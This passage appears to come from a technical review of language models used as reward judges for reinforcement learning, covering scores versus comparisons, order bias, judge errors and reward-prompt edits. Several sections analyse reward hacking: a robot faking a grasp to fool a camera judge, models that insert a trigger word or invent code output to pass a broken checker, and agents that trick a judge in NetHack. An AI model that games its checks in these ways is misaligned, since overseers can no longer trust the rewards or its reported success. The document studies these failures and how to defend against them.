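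Preferences were the only form that produced useful rewards in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on MiniWob, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell well behind on NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall.

Code depended on symbolic features, meaning facts about the state that a program can read directly. On MetaWorld, a program that GPT-4o wrote to work from camera images led to 0% success, or 79% when the researchers also supplied an expert demonstration. With measurements of the robot's own position instead of images, success was 5% without background knowledge about the environment and 76% with it. Code from Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, led to only 10% success with the same measurements and background knowledge. Preferences from PaliGemma, a smaller open model that reads images, led to 72% success without a demonstration or background knowledge.

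This is good evidence that preferences are a safe first choice, but weaker evidence that comparison itself helps. The preferences passed through a reward model, which can average out a judge's inconsistent answers, whereas the scores went directly to the agent. A reward model trained on scores might have narrowed the gap on NetHack. For the robot tasks, the comparison was also closer to two separate judgements, because the prompt showed PaliGemma each image in turn and asked whether it satisfied the task. Preferences could still fail when the judge did not understand the scene. On one sweeping task, agents succeeded only 15% of the time until the researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on captioned images.

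### Why ranking did not help ONI

ONI's comparison is fairer in one respect, because ONI-classification and ONI-ranking both train a reward model. Zheng and colleagues found no significant gain from ranking over classification, even though a yes-or-no label gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare artefact.

They suggest that their tasks take place so early in NetHack that agents see only a small fraction of its messages. Even if the fraction is small, the number of messages is large. Even the ONI-ranking agents that failed to learn had seen about 70,000 different captions, and the yes-or-no versions labelled more than ten times as many.

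The explanation works better if it is about kinds of event rather than individual captions. Many captions differ only in the name of a monster or the amount of gold, which is consistent with ONI-classification learning just as well from 1% of its labels. If most captions fall into a few groups that are clearly helpful or clearly not, ranking them adds little.

The agent may also benefit little from finer rewards. ONI sharply reduces the reward for repeated events, so the agent gets the most reward by causing many different helpful events, and their relative values matter less. Zheng and colleagues tried a finer reward by using the classifier's probability as the reward instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, and the agents did about as well. But the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 during training, so this reward was almost binary too.

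Labels for pairs arrived more slowly, but a shortage of labels is a less likely cause, since a larger server did not help.

The experiment also varied more than the form of the question. The yes-or-no prompt included four labelled examples and the ranking prompt had none, while the ranking model could read the game state as well as the message. These differences could have hidden an advantage for either form. A better test would use matching prompts and networks and start the agents deeper in the dungeon. One practical benefit of ranking was that it worked with the same intrinsic reward weight on every task, whereas the classifier's weight was four times as high on the sparse tasks as on the score task.

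### Ties, grades and rubrics

The simplest form of judgement between a bare score and a forced choice is a comparison that allows a tie. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues included the answer "neither" in Motif because it reduces the noise from mistaken choices and helps normalise the reward.

A graded scale gives more information than a yes or no, provided that the judge uses the grades consistently. Its answers can still tie. A designer who can see the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each grade k can calculate an expected score:

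s = Σ k · p(k)

Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% probability of a grade of 4 and a 40% probability of a 3, and gives another attempt 90% and 10%. Taking the most likely grade gives both attempts a 4, but their expected scores are 3.6 and 3.9. If the probabilities are not available, the designer can request several scores and average them. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *J1* that averaging repeated scores reduced ties and made their judges more accurate.

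A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, such as whether a report is readable and whether it follows the instructions. This makes each question easier to answer, but the agent may improve only on the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. How the designer combines the scores also matters a good deal.

Another option is to collect scores and keep only their order. *GOPO* (2026) trains language models on ranked rewards. Throughout training, its models earned higher average rewards than models trained with GRPO, and they reached higher benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints.

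### When every attempt is good

Scores become less useful as an agent improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to plan trips and write research reports. They report that scores bunched between 0.8 and 0.9 once most attempts were decent. When they repeatedly scored the attempts at one request, the noise in the scores was about as large as the differences between attempts.

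GRPO can magnify noise in the scores because it divides by their standard deviation. If two attempts score 0.84 and 0.86, their converted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8. The agent therefore learns just as strongly from the smaller difference, even though it may be pure noise.

ArenaRL instead has the judge compare attempts at the same request. Its agents did substantially better than those trained with standard methods. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tested the choice of reward more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web and write long answers. They kept the judge and training data the same but changed how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. Before this training, the model scored 32.13 on their test.

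| Source of the reward | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Rubric scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Rubric scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Share of comparisons won, all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.15 | 51.81 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The model trained on one overall score had lost its gains by the end of training, while the model trained on comparisons kept improving. But a model trained with GDPO, a variant of GRPO designed for several scores, caught up with the one trained on comparisons. Combining rubric scores in a better way therefore helped about as much as replacing them with comparisons.

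The tournaments' lead is less certain. In a tournament, the judge picks winners from small groups of attempts, the winners compete again, and an attempt earns points for each round it wins. Yang and colleagues tested ten settings with different group sizes and numbers of repeat tournaments. The final scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 with no clear pattern, so part of the best setting's lead is probably luck. They also used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge attempts during training and to grade the test, so the trained models may have learned to produce what that judge favors as well as to write better reports.

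### Order bias

A judge that compares two items can favour one because of its position in the prompt. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, Whitehouse and colleagues found that an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% of the time when the order was reversed.

They then trained judges of both forms on the same 22,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The scoring judge rated each answer from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if it gave the better answer the higher score. The table shows results on a large set of answers whose correctness is known. A comparing judge counts as right only if it chooses correctly in both orders, and a "flip" means its choice changed with the order. The equivalent problem for a scoring judge is a tie. In the last column, flips and ties get half credit.

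| Judge | Right | Flips or ties | Right, with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, comparing | 39.1% | 36.8% | 57.5% |
| 8B, comparing, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B, scoring | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, comparing | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B, scoring | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

Scoring looks much better than comparison in the first column, but the advantage almost disappears in the last. When the model's preference flips with the order of the options, it has in effect judged them tied. A designer who runs both orders can record these flips as ties and lose little accuracy. If the designer runs only one order, the agent is trained on an arbitrary answer in these cases.

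How much order bias matters depends on how the labels are used. In Motif's random pairs, a message appears first about as often as second, so a preference for one position mostly adds noise and shrinks the gaps between fitted scores. In a group of eight attempts, much less of the bias averages out. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, so comparisons become less reliable in the same situation that makes scores bunch together. To counter the bias, ArenaRL has the judge rate both attempts in each order and adds up the ratings.

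### Circular preferences and the cost of comparing

A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits these *intransitive* answers, because r(A) would have to be higher than itself. With one answer for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three scores are equal. Each item wins half of its comparisons, so the win rates are equal too. A knockout tournament produces a winner, but which item wins depends on which pair is compared first.

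Circular answers also increase the number of comparisons needed. With consistent answers, a sorting method can put 100 messages in order with roughly 660 comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that circular answers push the number towards that needed to compare every pair, which is 4,950, or 9,900 if each pair is shown in both orders. Scoring the same messages takes 100 calls.

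In *J1*, judges that compared two answers wrote about 500 tokens (word fragments) per judgement, and judges that scored one answer at a time wrote 300 to 400. At those lengths, comparing every pair of eight attempts in both orders would take 56 calls and about 28,000 tokens, while scoring each attempt once would take 8 calls and about 2,800 tokens.

ArenaRL uses a seeded tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. The judge first compares each attempt with a reference attempt, and the tournament then pairs the strongest with the weakest so that good attempts don't eliminate each other early. For 16 attempts, this takes about 30 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Zhang and colleagues found the tournament nearly as accurate as comparing every pair, but they used the full set of comparisons as the standard, so their result measures agreement with the same judge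 rather than with users.

Tournaments do not always reduce the number of comparisons. A knockout among eight attempts takes seven comparisons. One of Yang and colleagues' best settings ran four knockouts, which took 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair once. *RewardAnything* (2025) instead scores and ranks all the candidates in a single call. But longer lists amplify position bias, and they have far too many possible orders to try them all.

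### Choosing a form

Code is the best choice when a program can read the relevant facts and someone can state the rule. It takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time.

A yes or no answer suits events that are clearly helpful or not, and outcomes the judge can recognise without seeing an alternative. It also suits labelling during training, because each answer becomes a reward immediately and has a natural zero. Graded scores are worth trying when partial success matters, especially if the system will reuse each score many times. For this reason, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats scoring as the default in such cases. A rubric is useful when success has several parts that a single score would not distinguish.

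Comparisons are more useful than scores in open-ended tasks such as NetHack, where there is no obvious standard for a good observation but the judge can tell which of two shows more progress. They work best when the designer can collect many pairs and train a reward model on them. If episodes vary in length, the designer also needs to choose the reward model's zero point deliberately.

A small trial can show whether to use scores or comparisons for several attempts at the same request. The designer can score each attempt several times and check how the variation in its scores compares with the differences between attempts, then compare pairs in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. If the scores are mostly noise but the verdicts rarely change, comparisons are worth the extra computation. If the scores are mostly noise and the verdicts often change, the judge cannot distinguish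 the attempts, and a stronger judge or a more specific question will help more than switching from scores to comparisons.

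## How judging errors affect what the agent learns

The effect of a judge's mistakes on training is easiest to calculate when they are random.

### Random errors

Suppose the judge gives one verdict per run, worth 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. It approves a successful run with probability t and a failed run with probability f, so f is the false positive rate and 1 − t is the false negative rate. A policy that succeeds with probability p then earns, on average,

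tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Suppose the judge accepts a successful run with probability t = 0.9 and a failed run with probability f = 0.2. A policy that succeeds in 30% of runs then earns an average reward of 0.41, and one that succeeds in 60% earns 0.62. The judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.21, but the better policy still earns more, as it will whenever t is greater than f. If t equals f, the verdicts carry no information about success. If t is less than f, policies that fail more often earn more, so the agent learns to fail.

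Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same relationship in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* for language models that learn from an automatic checker. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out how it affects training with GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In their simplified model, the speed of learning is proportional to (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. As long as t is greater than f, random errors change how fast the agent learns but not what it eventually learns. When they trained a model to write Python code with artificial errors in its rewards, accuracy rose if t was greater than f and fell if t was less than f, as predicted.

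Real training runs stop before learning levels off, so slower learning often means a worse agent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a Qwen model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though t − f was still 0.4. One kind of error can also do more harm than the other. In Rad and colleagues' code experiments, the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With t − f at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

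The formula also assumes one verdict per run. If the judge checks every step, the agent can collect a false approval at any step, so a long useless run can earn more reward than a short successful one.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Random errors affect all failures equally. Now suppose that one particular behaviour always fails, but the judge approves it 80% of the time. For example, a robot that should lift a cup might close its gripper just in front of it, which looks like a grasp from the camera's angle. This behaviour earns 0.8. An honest policy earns more only if

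0.2 + 0.7p > 0.8, or p > 0.857

Faking the grasp therefore earns more reward than any policy with a success rate below about 86%. False negatives make this worse. If t were 0.7, even a perfect policy would earn only 0.7, which is less than the agent would earn by faking the grasp.

This failure is hard to predict from the judge's average error rate. If one failed run in a hundred contains the fake grasp, f rises only from 0.200 to 0.206. If the agent then learns to do only the fake grasp, f rises to 0.8. But t − f is still positive, at 0.1, so someone who assumed random errors would expect the agent to keep improving slowly.

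Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained on GPT-3's labels in the Ultimatum Game were about as accurate as the labels. If GPT-3's errors had been random, the agents could have averaged them out and become more accurate than the labels. But GPT-3 had answered in advance, so any wrong answer about a proposal was repeated each time the proposal came up, and the agent learned it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors by training language models on arithmetic with a deliberately broken checker. One version approved any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. With "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working, but it stopped improving because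 it was rewarded whether or not its answer was right. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model produces the trigger before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. A common trigger that tends to appear in bad answers leads to collapse. A rare trigger usually disappears, because the correct rewards discourage it before the model has produced it often enough to learn it.

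They also found that a checker with fewer initial errors can do more damage. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When the researchers halved this range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, the models did worse. The one-sided errors seem to have led the models to consistently over- or underestimate.

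These errors were planted in a simple task, and the trained systems are language models rather than game-playing agents. The fake grasp calculation depends on neither of these conditions, but it doesn't predict how soon a particular agent would find such a behaviour.

### False approvals and weak agents

The same judge is less useful to a weak agent than to a strong one. The share of approved runs that really succeeded is

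tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If the judge approves 90% of successes (t = 0.9) and 20% of failures (f = 0.2), an agent that succeeds in 30% of runs gets 0.27/0.41, or about 66%, of its rewards for successes. For an agent that succeeds in 5% of runs, the share is 0.045/0.235, or about 19%. About four in five of its rewards are for failures, because it fails so often. A designer who tests the judge on equal numbers of successes and failures will find that 82% of its approvals are right, but that figure doesn't apply at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds.

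If the errors are random, the agent can still learn, but it needs many more runs. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% takes about twice as many runs with this judge as with a perfect one. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes more than five times as many. If the errors depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent may be rewarded for a failure it can repeat long before it has many real successes.

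Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics, using a language model as the judge, and tested them on six sets of problems. The weakest, a small Llama model, fell from an average score of 12.6% before training to 8.7% after, while a Qwen model that started at 25.2% rose to 29.6%. The Llama model's low starting point may explain its decline, but with only four models and a judge whose errors were probably not random, other explanations are possible.

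Rewards can become less reliable as an agent gets stronger, because its wrong answers can be more convincing. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker, which had no reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, so f was 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones. They compared different models rather than following one model through training.

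### Successes the judge never rewards

An agent can often work around false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

No such workaround exists for a goal that the language model never suggests, such as making a wood pickaxe in ELLM's version of Crafter. For that skill, t is zero. The agent may make a pickaxe by accident, but it gets no reward that would lead it to do so again. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

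A judge that recognised 21 of Crafter's 22 achievements perfectly and never recognised the other would still have an average t of 95%. But if the one it missed was making a wood pickaxe, the agent might never learn to mine stone, which requires the pickaxe, or to do anything that depends on stone.

Repeating the same query will not help if the model never gives the missing answer. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, telling the model what the agent has already achieved, putting facts about the game in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the task. Of these, only the novelty reward does not depend on the language model eventually suggesting the pickaxe.

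### Rewarding the change in a score

*Potential-based reward shaping* is a way of adding guidance to a task's reward without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted sum of these additions is

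γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts in the same state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any potential, even a completely wrong one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a bad potential can steer the agent in the wrong direction for a long time.

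If a door has a potential of 0 when closed and 1 when open, and γ = 0.99, opening it earns 0.99. Closing it on the next step earns −1, which is worth −0.99 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing it.

Most rewards from language models don't have this form. Motif and ONI reward the agent for opening a door but don't subtract that reward when it closes the door. Shrinking the reward for repeats limits how much the agent can gain from a loop but doesn't eliminate the gain. Lafite-RL's judge rates each move separately, and its ratings don't necessarily add up to zero when the arm returns to where it started. In Kwon and colleagues' games, the judge's verdict replaces the task's reward, so there is no separate task reward for the theorem to apply to.

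Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, borrow the idea to deal with unreliable judges. A language model compares pairs of consecutive states, possibly several times each, and a reward model learns a score σ(s) from its answers. The agent's reward is the change in that score:

r = σ(s′) − σ(s)

If the judge prefers the second state nine times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with a score difference of about 2.2. The difference falls to about 0.85 if the judge prefers that state seven times out of ten, and to zero if it is evenly split. Because the reward is this difference, the agent gets little or no reward where the judgments are inconsistent. Using differences also removes the arbitrary zero point of scores learned from comparisons.

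The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to Lin and colleagues' method, which leaves out γ and uses no reward from the environment. Their agents therefore pursue whatever the judge prefers. Leaving out γ also means that going back and forth through the door earns a net reward of 0.01 when the discount factor is 0.99. Lin and colleagues still needed to subtract a penalty at each step to prevent reward hacking, but the size of the penalty mattered much less than when they used the scores directly as rewards.

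They tested the method in grid worlds with keys and locked doors and on simulated robots. In the grid worlds, with accurate judges such as GPT-4, agents using the method usually learned faster than agents using direct scores. With one query per pair, the weaker judges failed in both worlds with locked doors, whichever reward the agent used. Mixtral, for example, ranked only 65% of pairs correctly in the world with one door. Querying Mixtral five times per pair gave the best results in all four environments where they tried this. With artificial labels that were only 60% accurate, ten queries per pair brought the agent close to the best possible return.

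The artificial errors were random, however, and random errors are the easiest to average out. A judge that is consistently wrong produces a large reward in the wrong direction. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prompt told the judge to compare speeds, and weaker models rewarded the robot for going ever faster instead of moving forward without falling. Direct scores worked better there.

### Votes, thresholds and abstention

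A designer can also query the judge several times about each run and combine the verdicts. The table shows the effect when t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, assuming the judge's errors are independent between queries. The last column covers the fake grasp, which the judge approves with probability 0.8 on each query.

| Approve if | t | f | Real successes among approvals, at p = 0.05 | Success rate needed to beat the fake grasp |
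|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single verdict is yes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 19% | 86% |
| At least two of three say yes | 0.97 | 0.10 | 33% | 91% |
| All three say yes | 0.73 | 0.01 | 83% | 70% |
| Any of three says yes | 1.00 | 0.49 | 10% | 99% |

A majority vote reduces both kinds of random error, but it makes the judge more likely to accept the fake grasp, because each verdict on that behaviour is wrong more often than not. Requiring three yes verdicts reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and accepting a single yes does the reverse. By Rad and colleagues' formula, an agent that succeeds in 5% of runs learns fastest when all three verdicts must be yes, whereas one that succeeds in 60% learns faster from a majority vote. A strict rule is therefore most useful early in training, provided the agent succeeds often enough to receive some reward.

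Raising the threshold on a graded score, such as ELLM's similarity threshold, can prevent the agent from being rewarded for failures, but it can also withhold reward for real successes. If the judge scores a failure higher than a real success, no threshold can reject the failure and still accept the success.

Abstention means giving no verdict when the judge is unsure. If the designer drops every run on which the three verdicts disagree, the error rates on the remaining runs fall to about 0.1% for successes and 1.5% for failures, but this removes 27% of the successes and 48% of the failures. Recording the dropped runs as zeros instead would turn the successes among them into false negatives. Abstention doesn't catch the fake grasp either, since the judge approves it in about 98% of the cases where all three verdicts agree.

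Repeated verdicts are rarely independent. Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-3 at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, so repeating a prompt would have added almost no information. Verdicts from different models are often not fully independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

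Rechecking only the rejected runs targets false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points when TinyV, a small model, rechecked answers that a rule had rejected. Cai and colleagues tried the same thing, but average scores fell for three of their four models, possibly because the second check wrongly approved some answers. They did better by using the rechecks only to estimate the rule's false negative rate and adjusting the training update to match. This beat the rule alone on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

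If both error rates are known, the designer can also correct the reward itself:

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (t − f)

With the error rates used here, the correction sets the reward for an approval to 1.14 and for a rejection to −0.29, so the average reward is exactly 1 for successes and 0 for failures. GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel a correction made before it, so Cai and colleagues apply theirs afterwards. The correction can't identify which approvals were false, and the fake grasp would still earn more than an average failure.

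When a judge's false positives depend on the agent's behaviour, training needs a second check that doesn't make the same errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated their broken checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker on every tenth training step was enough to get models that had stopped improving to improve again, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

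## Changing an agent's behaviour by editing the reward prompt

A user who dislikes what an agent does can reword the reward prompt and train again, which is much easier than rewriting a reward function. But the edit reaches the agent only indirectly. The agent never reads the prompt, so an edit has no effect on an agent that has finished training. In a system like Motif, the steps are

prompt → judge's labels → reward model → policy

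Each step can weaken or magnify the edit's effect. If the judge already ranked finding gold above bumping into a wall, a prompt that favours gold won't change that label. If the edit changes a message's score but the score stays below Motif's threshold, the agent still gets zero reward for that message.

A small edit to the reward prompt can change the agent's behaviour a lot, because training steers the agent toward whichever strategy earns more. Suppose one strategy earns 10.0 and a completely different one earns 9.8. If an edit takes 0.3 off the first strategy's reward, the second now earns more, and the agent may end up playing in a way that was hard to predict from the new wording.

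### Three edits to one prompt

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues tested such edits on NetHack. They started from a prompt with no hints about how to play and added one of three instructions. For each version, Llama 2 relabelled the same 500,000 pairs of observations, and the researchers used the labels to train a new reward model and new agents. The table compares these agents with those trained on the prompt without hints. Each figure is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

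| Agent | Prefer | Never prefer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Maximising gold | Fighting, going down | 106% more gold (64% to 157%) |
| Descender | Going down | Fighting, collecting gold | 17% more descents (9% to 26%) |
| Monster Slayer | Fighting | Collecting gold, going down | 150% more kills (140% to 161%) |

All three edits changed the agent's behaviour in the intended direction, but the size of the change was hard to predict. The interval for gold runs from about 1.7 times to more than 2.5 times as much. The changes might also be smaller for a user who started from Motif's usual prompt, which already mentions gold, monsters and stairs.

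The Descender's gain may have been small because its prompt told the judge never to favour fighting, and Motif's agents had used their fighting skills to survive on deeper levels. The original prompt may also have already rewarded most of what helps an agent go down. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The researchers also checked which messages rose furthest in each reward model's ranking. For the Monster Slayer, these included "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!", so the reward favoured being in a fight as well as winning one. The question displayed before an attack on the player's own dog also rose, as the prompt's request for combat didn't exclude pets. One message that rose for the Descender was about a full moon, which has little to do with stairs.

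A user can make this comparison before training an agent. It would have revealed the problem with the dog, but it can't show how often an agent would act on that problem.

### Goals that include a "but not"

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues reported only the behaviour that each prompt asked for, so their results don't show whether the Gold Collector fought less. Zheng and colleagues used ONI to measure both gold collection and fighting. They trained one agent to collect gold without killing monsters and another to kill monsters without collecting gold, with no reward from the game itself. Each agent concentrated on its own goal.

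The simplified ELLM's two agents behaved almost alike because both goals mention gold, combat, killing monsters and the dungeon. In a sum of word embeddings, "never" only adds another vector and doesn't reverse the meaning of the words after it. The test doesn't show whether an embedding of the whole sentence would have done better.

For each goal, the ONI researchers changed the goal sentence in the prompt and relabelled its four examples to match. The combat prompt labelled killing a goblin as helpful and collecting five gold pieces as unhelpful, and the gold prompt reversed these labels. The examples cover the same events that the researchers measured. If they had changed only the goal sentence, the judge would have had an instruction to avoid gold alongside an example that labelled gold as extremely helpful. Editing the examples along with the goal avoids this conflict.

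A prohibition in the prompt is also weaker than a penalty, because neither ONI nor Motif subtracts reward when the agent does what the prompt forbids. The Gold Collector has no reason to seek a fight, but it loses nothing by fighting a monster that blocks its way to gold. If the agent also trains on the game's score, it may still earn points for the kill. A user who wants the agent to avoid a behaviour needs to add a penalty for it.

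If a user edited the prompt halfway through an ONI run, the labels from the old prompt would stay in ONI's table. The agent would then train on a mixture of two goals unless the user cleared those labels.

### The same meaning, a different strategy

Users may also change the wording without meaning to change the goal. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues wrote a second version of Motif's usual prompt with nearly the same meaning. They called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the judge which one showed "improvement" instead of "progress", and told it to comment on its uncertainty. They also changed the required answer format, so they had to adjust the code that searched for the judge's choice.

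On the score task, the new wording made no significant difference, whether or not the agents also received the game's score as a reward. On the Oracle task, agents trained with the usual prompt learned to make another monster look like the Oracle, while agents trained with the new wording went down into the dungeon to find the real one.

The researchers think the score task is more robust because many kinds of play can earn a good score. The Oracle task rewards only one outcome, and the agent had two very different ways to achieve it. A small change in the intrinsic reward could affect which one the agent discovered first, and the large reward for success would then reinforce that one.

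The second prompt contains no instruction to discourage the trick, so a user comparing the two prompts could not have predicted the result. The experiment does not show that asking about uncertainty makes agents more honest, because it included only one alternative wording, which differed from the original in several ways. The result does suggest training with at least two wordings when a task has a narrow definition of success, and then watching the agents play, because the success rate does not distinguish between the two strategies.

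### Which parts of the prompt matter

Kwon and colleagues varied the parts of their prompt for the "stubborn" negotiating style separately. They replaced the word "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare "froward". They swapped the three example negotiations for others, including sets whose answers were all yes or all no. They also tried two other sets of explanations that a user might have written, and a prompt with no explanations.

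| Prompt | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 |
| Different keyword | 0.91 |
| Different examples | 0.93 |
| Different or no explanations | 0.79 |
| Small network, for comparison | 0.58 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 was fairly robust to the wording and that the quality of the explanations mattered most. As in the Ultimatum Game, a few examples fit many rules. If Alice repeats a proposal until the talks fail, stubbornness could mean repeating yourself or refusing to make a deal, and an explanation specifies which is meant. A user who wants to correct the judge should therefore revise the explanations before trying synonyms.

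Changing the keyword tripled the labelling error rate from 3% to 9%, and changing the explanations raised it to 21%. The researchers didn't train agents on these labels, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. It would depend on whether the extra errors were random or favoured one kind of negotiation.

Some parts of the prompt make little difference. In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues found no clear benefit from including a description of the task. When they removed it, the judge's accuracy rose by about 8% and the agents' by about 9% with one explained example, but fell by about 4% and 5% with ten unexplained examples.

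### One description for each skill

A single prompt becomes a poor tool when the user wants a sequence of different behaviours. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, split the work between several prompts. They described five skills for NetHack:

- the Discoverer explores a level, collects items and survives fights;
- the Descender looks for stairs down;
- the Ascender looks for stairs up;
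- the Merchant finds shopkeepers and trades with them;
- the Worshipper finds altars, which reveal whether items are cursed.

For each description, Llama 3.1 70B labelled pairs of observations, and the system fitted a separate reward model to the labels, as in Motif. A larger Llama model then wrote code that determines when each skill can start and when it should stop, and a program that switches between skills during training. The agent is a single network that takes the current skill as an extra input and trains on that skill's reward.

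After training, a user can describe a new task in ordinary language. The larger model writes a short program that chooses which skill to run, and the agent follows it without further training. If the user wants the agent to visit a shop before going deeper, the program can run the Merchant and then the Descender.

The first attempt didn't separate the skills well enough. NetHack's messages had given the judge enough context to reward general progress, but not enough for more specific preferences. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues added the dungeon level, the character's experience level, and what had changed over the last 100 steps to the judge's input. An edit to a reward prompt can only work if the judge has the information needed to apply it. Without information about which way the agent is travelling, for example, the judge can't reward going up instead of down, however the prompt is worded.

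The table shows success rates averaged over nine combinations of three training runs and three generated programs. Motif and the embedding method needed separate training for each task, while MaestroMotif reused the same skills.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3% |
| Reach the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, a town in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
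| Collect gold and kill 25 monsters on the first three levels, then quit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain experience on level one, then sell an item and survive | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Find the Mines, eat there when hungry, then reach the Oracle's level | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |

An agent trained on both the task's own reward and the game's score reached the Mines 3.2% of the time. A language model that picked the game's actions directly reached them 0.1% of the time. MaestroMotif's agents also completed an average of 0.66 transactions with shopkeepers, compared with 0.08 for Motif's.

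The differences on these hard tasks are large, but they are partly due to the choice of skills. The tests included trading with shopkeepers and checking items for curses, which are exactly what the Merchant and the Worshipper had practised. The other methods had to discover the useful steps from a single reward. The comparison is good evidence for dividing a long task into described skills, but weaker evidence that a user who knows little about NetHack could choose those skills.

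When the agent practised the skills in separate episodes, it never learned to earn the reward for most of them. When it practised them in the same episode, it learned the basic skills first and used them to reach places, such as shops, where the others were useful. Changing one skill's description could therefore affect the other skills, because the agent might no longer reach the places where it practises them.

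In MaestroMotif, the user can write a new task description or a new skill description. A new task description changes only the program and takes effect immediately, and the user can read the program before running it. A new skill description requires new labels and more training. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks can't be built from the available skills, and these tasks require a new skill description.

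### Reward models that read a principle

Every new goal in Motif needs new labels, because the reward model doesn't take the prompt as input. *RewardAnything* removes this step for chatbots. Its reward model calculates a score

S(P, Q, X)

where P is a written principle, Q is the user's request and X is an answer. The same answer can score well under one principle and badly under another. A customer service bot might need short answers, for example, while a research assistant needs detailed ones. The designer changes P and gets different rewards from the same model.

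The researchers wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer. They trained the model by reinforcement learning to explain, score and rank groups of answers according to a given principle. Most of its reward came from agreement with a reference ranking, and large mistakes reduced the reward more than small ones. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers is a worse error than swapping the last two.

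The researchers report that existing reward models performed poorly when given new principles and that theirs adapted without retraining. In a case study, they used their model to train a chatbot, guiding its rewards only with written principles.

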